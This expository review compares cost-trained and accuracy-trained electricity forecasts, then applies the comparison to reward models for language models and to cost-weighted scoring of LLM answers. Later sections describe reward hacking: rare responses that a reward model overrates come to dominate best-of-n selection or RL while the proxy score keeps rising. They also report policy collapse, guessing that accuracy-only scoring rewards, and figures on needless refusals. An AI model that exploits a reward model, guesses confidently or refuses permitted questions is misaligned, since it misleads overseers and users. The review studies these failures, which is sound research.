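These savings depend heavily on the assumed penalty of €4 per kWh of load shedding. At 40 kW, the cost-trained forecasts avoided 20.4 kWh of shedding, worth €81 at that price, but saved only €71 in total. At 18 kW, they avoided shedding worth €983 and saved €875 in total. Other costs combined were therefore slightly higher with the cost-trained forecasts.

If the penalty were €1 per kWh and the schedules stayed the same, the saving would fall to 0.6 percent at 40 kW and 6.8 percent at 18 kW. Below about €0.50 per kWh, the accuracy-trained forecasts would be cheaper at 40 kW. Networks trained with the lower penalty would probably do somewhat better, since their forecasts would be less conservative. A penalty of €4 per kWh may be reasonable for a factory, but the load here was car charging, which many drivers could probably delay by an hour.

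Some of the load shedding also looks avoidable. Demand never exceeded 25 kW, so the 40 kW connection could fall short only when the battery was also charging, under a plan the operator could not change. A real operator would presumably stop charging before cutting off customers. This objection is weaker for the 18 kW limit, which demand could exceed even without charging. Saleptsis and colleagues suggest updating the plan during the day as a next step, which would test how much of the saving remains.

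At 40 kW, the cost-trained pair was cheaper than the accuracy-trained pair on only 24 of the 64 test days. It cost slightly more on many days and saved much more on a few, so a handful of unusual days could change the 3.78 percent figure considerably. The researchers also report only one set of trained networks, with no repeated runs. The result at 18 kW is more robust, since the cost-trained pair was cheaper on 46 of the 64 days.

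### Savings on larger grids

Manoharan (2026), in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, used public data from two European systems, one with nine zones from France to Poland and the other with the four zones of the German transmission network. Manoharan trained the same kind of neural network in two ways. The accuracy-trained version minimised the energy score, which extends the continuous ranked probability score to several places at once. The cost-trained version minimised the cost of dispatch, including a penalty of 80 per unit of missing renewable power and 5 per unit of surplus, in the simulator's own units.

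| Grid | Conditions | Saving from training on cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four German zones | Current renewable output | 2.82 |
| Nine European zones | Current renewable output | 3.31 |
| Nine European zones | 1.5 times current output | 4.93 |
| Nine European zones | Twice current output | 5.19 |
| Nine European zones | Current output, double shortage penalty | 2.76 |
| Nine European zones | Twice current output, double shortage penalty | 4.55 |

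On the German grid, the cost-trained model saved money even though its energy score was 18.5 percent worse. These figures have much stronger statistical support than the Milan results, because each combines three training runs with about 7,500 test hours per run. But the simulation treats every hour separately and leaves out ramp limits, batteries and the cost of starting up power stations.

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sequential Market Coordination via Value-oriented Renewable Energy Forecasting*, simulated both a day-ahead and a real-time market. Their test network had nine nodes, three generators, and two wind farms that could supply up to 79 percent of peak demand. Wind forecasts trained to minimize cost had a root mean squared error of 26 MW, compared with 18 MW for forecasts trained for accuracy, but they reduced the average cost by 2.9 percent. With less wind capacity,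 the saving was 2.4 percent.

The saving changed much more when the researchers varied the price of covering a wind shortage on the day.

| Extra cost of covering a shortage on the day, per MWh | Accuracy-trained | Cost-trained | Saving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $92,486 | $85,114 | 8.0 |
| $30 | $86,990 | $84,449 | 2.9 |
| $1 | $81,677 | $81,517 | 0.2 |

When a shortage costs only $1 extra, forecasting too low costs about as much as forecasting too high, so forecasting the mean is nearly the best choice.

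In Manoharan's experiment, doubling the shortage penalty had the opposite effect, reducing the saving from 3.31 to 2.76 percent. This may be because both models forecast a mean and a standard deviation for each zone, and the operator always schedules the mean minus one standard deviation. If this margin was too cautious for the original penalty, it would have been closer to the right size for the doubled one, and so would have hurt the accuracy-trained model less.

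The cost-trained model could compensate for a bad margin by forecasting a higher mean or a smaller standard deviation. Training for accuracy does not encourage either change. Part of the 2.82 to 5.19 percent may therefore come from correcting the margin, which an operator could do by changing a single number. Testing the accuracy-trained forecasts with several margins would have shown whether it does.

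Manoharan compares these savings with the 0.80 to 2.02 percent that Zhou and colleagues (2026) found on a 14-node network. In Zhou's study, the operator could buy reserves a day ahead and use them to correct errors on the day, which may account for some of the difference. This explanation would fit the Milan results, in which the operator with more room to correct errors also saved less.

### Better scores and correlated sites

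Manoharan trained five models on the German data to minimise cost plus a penalty for inaccurate forecasts, as measured by the energy score. The penalty had a different weight for each model. From the lowest weight to the highest, the energy score improved by 12 percent, but the cost changed by less than 0.1 percent and in no consistent direction.

The comparison suggests that a cost-trained model can be made more realistic with almost no increase in dispatch cost, which would be useful to an operator whose staff want to check the forecasts against actual output. However, it used only one training run per weight. It also did not test whether a better accuracy-trained forecast would save money, because all five models were already minimising cost.

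Manoharan's main experiment concerned correlation between sites. Suppose two wind farms each have a 10 percent chance of falling 50 MW short. If the shortages are independent, both happen together 1 percent of the time. If the same weather causes both, this rises to as much as 10 percent, and an operator with 50 MW in reserve runs out up to ten times as often. Many researchers therefore put a lot of work into forecasts that capture how sites vary together.

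To measure the value of modelling correlation between zones, Manoharan built two sets of scenarios from past forecast errors. In the first set, each scenario took every zone's error from the same hour, which kept any real correlation. The second set shuffled each zone's errors separately, which removed the correlation but left each zone's forecast unchanged. Using the correlated scenarios saved an operator at most 0.64 percent, with renewable output at three times its current level and forecast errors at eight times their real size. With errors of realistic size, the saving never exceeded 0.5 percent. Manoharan had decided beforehand that a saving below 1 percent would be too small to matter in practice.

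With 200 scenarios instead of 20, the largest saving fell to 0.21 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The Gaussian copula, a standard formula for correlation, worked as well as the real pattern under realistic conditions, but with the exaggerated errors it led to costs 0.90 percent higher than ignoring correlation.

These results weaken the objection that scenarios for stochastic dispatch are hard to get right because they must capture correlations between many places. On these grids, getting those correlations wrong would have added very little to the cost. Correlation between hours may matter more, especially for batteries. Manoharan ran a version with four linked hours and ramp limits, in which the largest saving was 0.41 percent, but drew the scenarios for each hour independently.

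### Which error measures track battery profits

Many companies buy their forecasts and can't retrain them, so they need a way to choose between the ones on offer. *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) compares 192 forecasts of German day-ahead prices. For each one, it calculates what a battery owner would have earned from 2020 to 2024 by buying electricity in the hours forecast to be cheap and selling in the hours forecast to be expensive.

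For this owner, the shape of the price curve matters more than its level. Suppose the actual prices in four hours are €20, €30, €80 and €90, and ignore losses and running costs. A forecast of €30, €40, €90 and €100 is wrong by €10 every hour, but the owner still buys at €20 and sells at €90, making €70. A forecast of €30, €20, €90 and €80 is also wrong by €10 every hour, but it leads the owner to buy at €30 and sell at €80, making €50. The two forecasts have the same mean absolute error and root mean squared error. Maciejowska and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which two forecasts with identical errors on both measures lead to earnings of €24.68 and €0.16.

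The researchers tested how closely each measure's ranking of the 192 forecasts matched their ranking by profit. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The two batteries take one hour and three hours to charge fully.

| Measure | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| How many hours off the predicted price peak and trough are | 0.76 | 0.84 |
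| How much errors vary within the day | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Correlation of forecast and actual prices within the day | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Money lost per MWh by picking the wrong peak and trough | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The measure with the highest score for both batteries is close to a calculation of profit, so its success is not surprising. The correlation within the day is more informative because it doesn't depend on any particular battery, but it isn't fully reliable. By the end of 2024, its match with profit had fallen to 0.26 for the one-hour battery.

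The weak results for the two standard measures come from a set of fairly good forecasts. All 192 came from three established types of model, and in 2024 the average one earned 87 percent of what perfect foresight would have earned. Among such forecasts, a small difference in average error reveals little about profit, but this doesn't mean that a battery owner could use any forecast, however bad. Even within this set the choice matters, since the best forecast in 2024 earned 23 percent more than the worst.

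No single alternative to average error would suit both this battery owner and the operator in Milan. A price forecast that is always €10 too low doesn't harm the battery owner, because the cheap and expensive hours stay the same. But a load forecast that is always too low would be expensive in Milan, because the operator would keep reaching the import limit.

### Simpler ways to get most of the saving

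The Milan experiment compared cost-trained forecasts only with forecasts of the mean. An operator who knows that shortages cost more than surpluses has other options, such as scheduling from a higher or lower quantile or planning for many scenarios. Researchers who included these options found that the options recovered most of the gain from cost training.

In the market simulation of Zhang and colleagues, relying on wind that didn't arrive cost $30 per MWh, while failing to schedule wind that did arrive cost as little as $2. For these costs the newsvendor formula gives a quantile of 2/32, or 1/16, so the researchers also tested a forecast of the level that wind output has a 1 in 16 chance of falling below. This forecast achieved 72 percent of the saving without any training on dispatch costs. A better-chosen quantile might have closed more of the gap, because the researchers derived theirs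 from the prices of only one of the three generators. The comparison is also less exact because the quantile forecast came from a different type of model, based on decision trees.

*Decision-Focused Retraining of Forecast Models for Optimization Problems in Smart Energy Systems* (Beichter, Werling and colleagues, 2024) simulated 199 Australian homes with solar panels and batteries. Each home commits a day ahead to an hourly schedule for drawing power from the grid or supplying it. The researchers made deviations from the schedule ten times as expensive as ordinary imports. They trained forecasts of each home's net demand on several accuracy measures, then retrained each forecast partly on cost.

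| Original training | Daily cost before retraining | Daily cost after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | €5.53 | €5.07 |
| Median | €7.11 | €6.22 |
| 70th percentile | €4.60 | €4.49 |
| 75th percentile | €4.59 | €4.45 |
| 90th percentile | €11.14 | €8.82 |

Retraining on cost reduced the cost in every case. But switching from squared error to the 75th percentile, without training on cost, saved €0.94 a day, about twice as much as retraining the squared-error model. Retraining the 75th-percentile model saved another €0.14, or 3 percent. The paper's headline improvement of 7.29 percent is for this model too, but is measured against the cost with perfect foresight. These results may understate what training on cost can do, because the method kept accuracy as part of the goal and relied on a second neural network to estimate costs.

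Planning for several scenarios did even better than planning for a single quantile. In *Frequency-Calibrated Decision-Focused Learning for BESS Dispatch Under Renewable Uncertainty*, Meng, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated a large battery that compensates for day-to-day changes in German wind and solar output. They added each of ten typical errors to an accuracy-trained forecast and chose the battery schedule that was best on average over the ten resulting scenarios. This achieved 91 percent of the reduction in regret that training on cost did.

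| Experiment | Accuracy-trained forecast | Simpler method | Cost-trained forecast | Share of gain from simpler method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, average cost | $86,990 | $85,154 (quantile) | $84,449 | 72 |
| Zhang and colleagues, average cost | $86,990 | $84,362 (50 scenarios) | $84,449 | 103 |
| Beichter and colleagues, daily cost | €5.53 | €4.59 (quantile) | €4.45 | 87 |
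| Meng and colleagues, regret | 128.4 | 100.3 (10 scenarios) | 97.7 | 91 |

Using 20 scenarios instead of 50 raised the average cost in the market simulation to $84,478, slightly more than with the cost-trained forecast. The ten scenarios used for the battery may therefore have been too few to show what this approach could do. But using 50 in the market simulation took 64 minutes, compared with 5 seconds for a single forecast.

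A fixed quantile also has the drawback of applying the same caution in every hour, whereas a cost-trained model can learn to be cautious only when a limit is likely to bind. This would be valuable in Milan, where a high load forecast is useful when the connection is nearly full but otherwise makes the plan less efficient. A quantile forecast might still have recovered much of the 30.60 percent, and it would be easy to add to the experiment.

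### When training on cost made little difference

Some models trained to minimize cost hardly improved on those trained for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network by differentiating the optimality conditions of the dispatch problem. It saved 0.7 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for their own method and 2.1 percent for the quantile forecast. Meng and colleagues trained one model through a simplified, differentiable version of the battery problem, which reduced regret by only 4 percent. Their main method, which estimates the gradient by trying slightly different forecasts in the full problem, reduced it by 24 percent.

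Both weak results involve gradients that are hard to calculate or that belong to a simplified problem. This can't fully explain them, because Saleptsis and colleagues also differentiated the optimality conditions and reported the largest saving. Maciejowska and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Mandi and colleagues in which some cost-trained methods needed far more computation than conventional methods and still led to worse decisions. Manoharan's cost-trained models took roughly 5 to 40 times as long to train as the accuracy-trained ones.

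In the battery experiment, part of the gain came from using the battery less. Leaving it idle led to a regret of 114.7, lower than the 128.4 from scheduling it with the most accurate forecast. With the cost-trained forecast, the operator charged and discharged 61 percent less energy than with the most accurate one and reduced regret to 97.7. That is only 15 percent below the regret from leaving the battery idle, so the operator still missed most of the benefit that perfect foresight would bring.

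### Simulated costs and real ones

The researchers in all six studies calculated costs by simulation. The Milan grid is a working test site with a real battery, but Saleptsis and colleagues replayed its solar records on a computer and took the load data from elsewhere. Maciejowska and colleagues used hypothetical batteries and assumed that the owner was too small to affect prices.

Researchers usually train and test cost-trained forecasts with the same assumed prices, which favours these forecasts in simulation. Zhang, Jia and colleagues changed the prices after training and found that the advantage can disappear if shortages are cheaper than assumed.

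Real operators can also intervene by stopping a battery from charging, calling a large customer, or raising a forecast that looks too low. Each of these would prevent some of the expensive mistakes that accuracy-trained forecasts cause in a simulation, so the saving on a working grid could be smaller. It could also be larger on grids where a shortage costs more than the researchers assumed. Researchers could test this by alternating between the two kinds of forecast from week to week at the same site and comparing the bills.

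## Reward models: prediction accuracy and the behaviour that results

Developers of language models also train a model whose predictions drive decisions. This reward model estimates how good a response is, and the decisions are the responses the finished system gives. Developers can test a reward model by how often its estimates match people's judgements, or by how well the resulting policy (the system's way of producing responses) behaves. As with electricity forecasts, the two tests can give conflicting results.

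### Learning from comparisons

To collect training data, developers usually show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model has to turn these choices into a score for any response. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard method. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 depends on their scores, r₁ and r₂:

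P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

If the scores are 3 and 1, the reward model predicts that 88 percent of people would prefer the first response. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is:

log[1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)]

With scores of 3 and 1, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose the first response and 2.13 if they chose the second. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

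Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the response people preferred, on comparisons left out of its training. This measure counts every pair equally, however much harm a wrong choice would do.

### Turning scores into behaviour

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

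Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common algorithm for this training.

Each part of this process has a counterpart in dispatch.

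| Dispatch | Language model |
|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Reward model's scores |
| Schedule chosen from the forecast | Policy produced by selection or training |
| Actual cost | True reward, meaning how good the responses really are |
| Regret: extra cost compared with the best schedule | Regret: true reward lost compared with the best policy |

A grid operator can calculate the actual cost afterwards, but nobody can observe the true reward directly.

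### A rare response that becomes common

Suppose most of a language model's responses to a prompt are mediocre, some are helpful, and one in a thousand is harmful. The harmful responses are written in an odd format that people rarely saw when comparing responses. Reward model A rates every response correctly except the harmful ones, which it overrates. Reward model B underrates a third of the helpful responses.

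| Response | Share of responses (%) | True reward | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 for two thirds, 4 for the rest |
| Mediocre | 69.9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful | 0.1 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

On random pairs of responses that differ in quality, A picks the better one 99.5 percent of the time and B 67 percent. The next table shows the results of using each for best-of-n selection.

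| Responses to choose from | Harmful responses with A (%) | A's average score | True reward with A | True reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 64 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 256 | 22.6 | 10.5 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | 64.1 | 11.3 | 3.6 | 10.0 |

A is the better choice with four responses, but it is clearly worse by 64, and with 1,024 almost two thirds of what users see is harmful. A's own average score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would think the system was still improving.

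The number of responses matters because selection uses only the top of the score distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Whether or Where?* that when one response is selected from 64, it comes from the top 1 percent of scores about half the time. The share of selections affected by a flaw in the top 0.1 percent of scores at first grows almost in proportion to the number of responses, and it passes half at about 700 responses.

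Reinforcement learning can have the same result. With a standard penalty of weight λ, the best policy according to the reward model gives each response its original probability times exp(score/λ), rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. With A's scores, 2 percent of responses are harmful when λ is 1, 15 percent when it is 0.5, 91 percent when it is 0.25, and 100 percent when there is no penalty. A developer who doesn't know about the flaw has no obvious way to tell which of these penalties is strong enough.

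### Weather does not seek out errors

Dispatch has no real equivalent of this effect. The weather and customers determine how often grid forecasts are wrong. The operator's schedule affects what an error costs, but it can't make demand exceed the forecast more often. The past year's average error is therefore a reasonable guide to next year's.

Optimising against a reward model, whether by selecting responses or training a policy, shifts the output towards responses with high scores. Some of these score highly because the reward model overrates them, so errors that were rare in testing can become common in use, as they did in the example.

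A dispatch solver working from price forecasts does something similar, because it tends to pick generators whose costs the forecasts underestimate. But it has few generators to choose from, and their actual costs become known soon afterwards. A language model can write an enormous number of responses, and people have compared only a tiny fraction of them.

### What a small average error guarantees

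*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low error on its data but leads to a policy with high regret. The paper proves that a small enough average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

In the example, a reward model can rank the harmful response first only if it gets the difference between the harmful and helpful responses wrong by at least 10 points. This adds the least to the average error if the model overrates only the harmful response, which makes up 0.1 percent of the data. Even then it adds at least 0.01 points, so a reward model with a smaller average error must rank the helpful response first. If the harmful response made up only one in a million responses, the average error would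 have to be below 0.00001 points to guarantee this. In general, the average error has to shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest response, and a language model gives almost every possible response a tiny probability.

Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper describes a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. People can write a harmful answer in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some of these styles will be very rare in the training data, so the reward model can overrate one of them with almost no effect on its average error. If the permitted error is 1 percent and there are at least 100 harmful styles that don't overlap, no choice of training data is safe, because at least one style must make up 1 percent of the data or less.

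A penalty for moving away from the original model does not remove the problem if the original model gives bad responses a low enough probability. A well-behaved original model gives them a low probability, which also keeps them out of the comparisons people make.

These worst-case results show that a reward model with low error can still have a dangerous flaw, but they leave open whether ordinary training is likely to produce such a model.

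### How often rare errors cause harm

Gui and colleagues looked for such flaws in real reward models. In theory, the benefit of best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can get. If errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to a response's quality, choosing from more responses keeps helping. If large errors are somewhat more common than a bell curve allows, the benefit levels off, but best-of-n still beats a random pick. If extreme errors are much more common, the highest score eventually has almost no relation to quality, and best-of-n does no better than a random pick.

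Researchers tested 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 responses per prompt. They found few failures at the top of the score range, all in coding tasks. In another test, with up to 256 answers per maths problem, the share of correct answers showed no clear decline when the reward models saw both question and answer. When the question was hidden, the share with one reward model peaked at 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. These tests are reassuring for moderate numbers of responses, but 256 answers are too few to reveal a flaw that affects one response in 100,000.

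Errors on rare responses may also matter less in reinforcement learning than the formula with λ suggests. The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses training before that point and shows that each response's influence is proportional to its current probability. If a response starts out rare enough, overrating it barely changes the policy within a given training time. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, and for the result to hold over longer training, the response must start out much rarer.

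Some errors in a reward model even improve the resulting behaviour. Suppose the best response earns a reward of 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8, and the mediocre one is much more common at first. Training then makes the mediocre response more common still and can get stuck there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a very low score avoids this. Like the upward bias in the cost-trained demand forecasts, this error leads to a better decision. Shang and colleagues saw training get stuck in a similar way when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions. If one instruction was much easier, giving half the reward for following it could lead the model to learn only that one, while rewarding the model only for following both led it to learn both.

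### Ten reward models with different amounts of noise

To measure how well accuracy predicts regret, researchers need to know the true reward. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a reward model as a substitute for it. They trained ten reward models on the same set of comparisons but reversed a different share of the choices for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect predictors of it, which gave 90 pairs.

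For every pair, they measured accuracy and then used the imperfect reward model to improve a language model, by best-of-n and by PPO without a penalty. They estimated regret by calculating the share of the possible improvement that this achieved. If training on the true reward would raise the true reward by 2 points and training on the imperfect one raises it by 1.5, the share is 75 percent.

More accurate reward models generally led to better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Wen and colleagues attribute the higher correlation for best-of-n to its more limited and stable optimisation. Still, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

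If errors were normally distributed noise added to the true reward, accuracy would be enough to predict the outcome. With noise as variable as the true reward, a reward model would be 75 percent accurate, and each one-point gain in its score would raise the true reward by half a point. Some of the reward models didn't fit this pattern. When one model was used as the true reward, that reward hardly ever fell as selection became stronger, but when another was used, it eventually fell for nearly all the imperfect models.

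How well accuracy predicted regret also depended on which responses the test pairs compared. For PPO, accuracy predicted regret best on pairs of a very good response and an average one, while for best-of-n it predicted regret better on pairs of an average response and a poor one. PPO changed the policy more, so its responses were more often near the top of the range, where the reward model had to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

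The experiment probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is. Reversing choices at random spreads errors evenly, whereas the dangerous errors in the numerical example were all in one kind of response. The ten reward models also started from the same language model, so they may share faults that comparing them would not reveal.

### A benchmark for two different uses

Later work tested a more varied set of reward models. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones. They then used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on tasks in maths, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tasks.

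With PPO the relationship was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 before training, and about 60 after training with any suitable reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark. A low benchmark score was a warning sign, but above a certain level, higher scores brought little benefit.

Some reward models with top benchmark scores did not help at all. They were built on a different version of the language model than the policy was, or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using the reward model directly. A benchmark can't detect this mismatch because it tests the reward model without the policy.

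A high correlation also doesn't limit how badly a particular choice can turn out. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates the largest loss possible when someone chooses among candidates using a score with a given correlation. With 113 candidates, any correlation below 0.987 is compatible with the largest possible loss, so a correlation of 0.87 doesn't rule it out. This is again a worst case, and most scores with a correlation of 0.87 would lead to far better choices.

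A benchmark can better predict how a reward model will perform in use when it tests what the model will be used for. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of responses in which both are of good general quality but only one meets a particular user's needs. Scores on these pairs predicted better than scores on existing benchmarks how well reward models would personalise responses, under both best-of-n and PPO. Part of the advantage may come from using the same users' criteria to write the pairs and to judge the final responses.

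### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three benchmarks, and used another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, to check whether the reasoning behind each correct choice was sound.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B (%) | Accuracy, RRM-32B (%) | Correct choices with unsound reasoning, Qwen3-14B (%) | Correct choices with unsound reasoning, RRM-32B (%) |
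|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were almost equally accurate as reward models, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, even though its reward kept rising.

Unsound reasoning by the reward model could explain the collapse. In one of the paper's examples, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. A reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic response to the clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic response has a bulleted list. The test counts this judgement as correct. A policy that learns from many such judgements will learn to write lists, whether or not its responses are sympathetic.

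Lai and colleagues then calculated a stricter score, which counts a choice as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. On HelpSteer3, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.366 with the performance of the resulting policies, compared with 0.947 for the stricter score. The other two benchmarks gave similar results.

The size of this gap depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the six other reward models, the correlations on HelpSteer3, calculated from the paper's full results, are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. Accuracy was therefore a fairly good guide for those six, but it did not predict the collapse of one policy. Both sets of correlations are imprecise because there are so few reward models.

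The researchers also changed the reasoning directly by training some reward models to get only the answer right and others to get both the answer and the reasoning right. Policies trained with the second kind averaged higher scores, at 61.7 compared with 59.4 for the larger reward models and 59.7 compared with 57.6 for the smaller ones. At each size, the two kinds of reward model differed by less than a percentage point in accuracy on HelpSteer3.

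Shang and colleagues also found only weak correlations between reward models' accuracy and the results of training with them, and this finding did not depend on a single collapse. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. They designed a version of accuracy that ignores wrong rankings unlikely to affect training, such as those where every rejected response scores below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative.

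### Why developers should keep testing accuracy

Testing a reward model's accuracy takes far less computation than testing the policy that results from it. For their best-of-n experiment, Wen and colleagues had to produce and score about 35 million responses. Measuring accuracy on the same 2,733 prompts takes two responses per prompt for each reward model. Reinforcement learning also requires a separate training run for every reward model, so a developer with 100 candidates can't realistically try them all.

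Accuracy tests also help developers locate a fault. If a finished chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, developers can't tell from its behaviour alone whether the reward model rated such advice highly or the training failed to follow the reward model's scores. They can find out by checking how the reward model ranks the dangerous advice against a safe answer. If the dangerous advice scores higher, they need to fix the reward model, and more comparisons of that kind would be a good start. If the safe answer scores higher, the problem is more likely to be in the training.

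In best-of-n selection, a reward model's accuracy can be a very good guide to its regret. Viola examined 70 cases in which a reward model chose the best of 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. Ranking the reward models by accuracy on pairs of answers to the same question closely matched ranking them by regret, with a typical rank correlation of 0.86. Ranking them by the correlation between scores and correctness across all questions matched less closely, at 0.64, because part of that correlation reflects how well the scores separate easy questions from hard ones.

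Developers can also make the tests more informative with modest extra effort. Wen and colleagues found that comparing five responses per prompt instead of two improved predictions of regret, and that adding responses was generally more useful than adding prompts. Gui and colleagues suggest checking the highest-scoring responses separately, which requires some labelled outcomes but no training. In their tests, this check was about as good as ordinary accuracy at predicting where limiting the number of responses would help. Unlike accuracy, it also indicates how many responses a developer can safely choose from.

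## Scoring a language model's answers by what each error would cost

Like the accuracy tests for reward models, most tests of language models' answers count every mistake equally. Many also give a refusal the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model should then always guess, since a wrong guess scores no worse than a refusal and a lucky one earns a point. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost every question, but it was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

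Kalai and colleagues suggest penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. With a single penalty for all questions, a wrong date in a pub quiz would still count as much as a wrong dose of medicine, so other researchers have given each error its own penalty.

### Four outcomes and their prices

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, test language models on 15,000 questions. Half have an answer and come from 17 existing tests in areas such as medicine, law and coding. The other half have no definite answer, for example because they leave out necessary information, so the model should refuse or ask for clarification. Every response earns or loses points:

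| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Question has an answer | +1 if right, −L if wrong | −R |
| Question has no answer | −L | +1 |

R is the cost of getting help elsewhere, such as from customer support, and is the same for every question. Lei and colleagues set it at 2.

L differs for each question. To estimate it, the researchers showed language models four questions at a time and asked which one, if answered wrongly, would do the most harm to an ordinary adult who relied on the answer, and which would do the least. They combined these choices into a scale with a median of 2, an average of 5.1 and a maximum of 105. A question about which of four drugs to give a woman with trembling hands and no stated diagnosis has an L of 14.56. A question about the body symmetry of an obscure species has an L of 0.91.

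### When a model should answer

Suppose a question has an answer, and the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Answering earns 1 with probability p and loses L otherwise, while refusing always costs R. The model should answer when:

p − (1 − p)L ≥ −R

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ (L − R)/(1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues' rule is the special case in which R is zero.

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Threshold if R = 0 | Threshold if R = 2 | Threshold if R = 8 |
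|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | Always answer |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

With R at 2, the threshold is zero or lower for half the questions in UtilityBench. If one of those questions has an answer, even a wild guess is at least as good as refusing.

A model deciding whether to refuse is like a council deciding whether to grit the roads, with refusal as the precaution. Compared with a right answer, a refusal scores 1 + R less and a wrong answer scores 1 + L less. The model should therefore refuse when its chance of being wrong is above the cost-loss ratio, (1 + R)/(1 + L). For L = 10 and R = 2, this threshold is 27 percent.

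The rule assumes that the question is certain to have an answer. Suppose the chance is only 50 percent, with the same L and R. Refusing then scores −0.5 on average, while answering scores at most −4.5 on average, even if the model is always right when an answer exists. A model can therefore lose many points by failing to detect that a question has no answer.

### More right answers, lower utility

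Lei and colleagues tested 20 models and scored each with a utility curve. They ranked a model's responses by its confidence in them and replaced every response with a refusal. They then restored the real responses one at a time, most confident first, and plotted the average utility at each step. The score is the area under this curve, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. A serious error therefore lowers the score more if the model was confident about it.

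The main ranking doesn't fully use this feature, because the researchers gave every answer a confidence of 1 and every refusal a confidence of 0. In a smaller test with five models, using the models' stated confidence improved all their scores.

The next table divides each model's responses by outcome, as a percentage of all 15,000 questions.

| Outcome | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
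| Right answer | 30.4 | 37.5 | 30.9 |
| Wrong answer to an answerable question | 12.6 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Answer to an unanswerable question | 10.2 | 18.8 | 4.1 |
| Correct refusal | 39.8 | 31.2 | 45.9 |
| Needless refusal | 7.0 | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Utility score | 0.735 | 0.730 | 0.823 |

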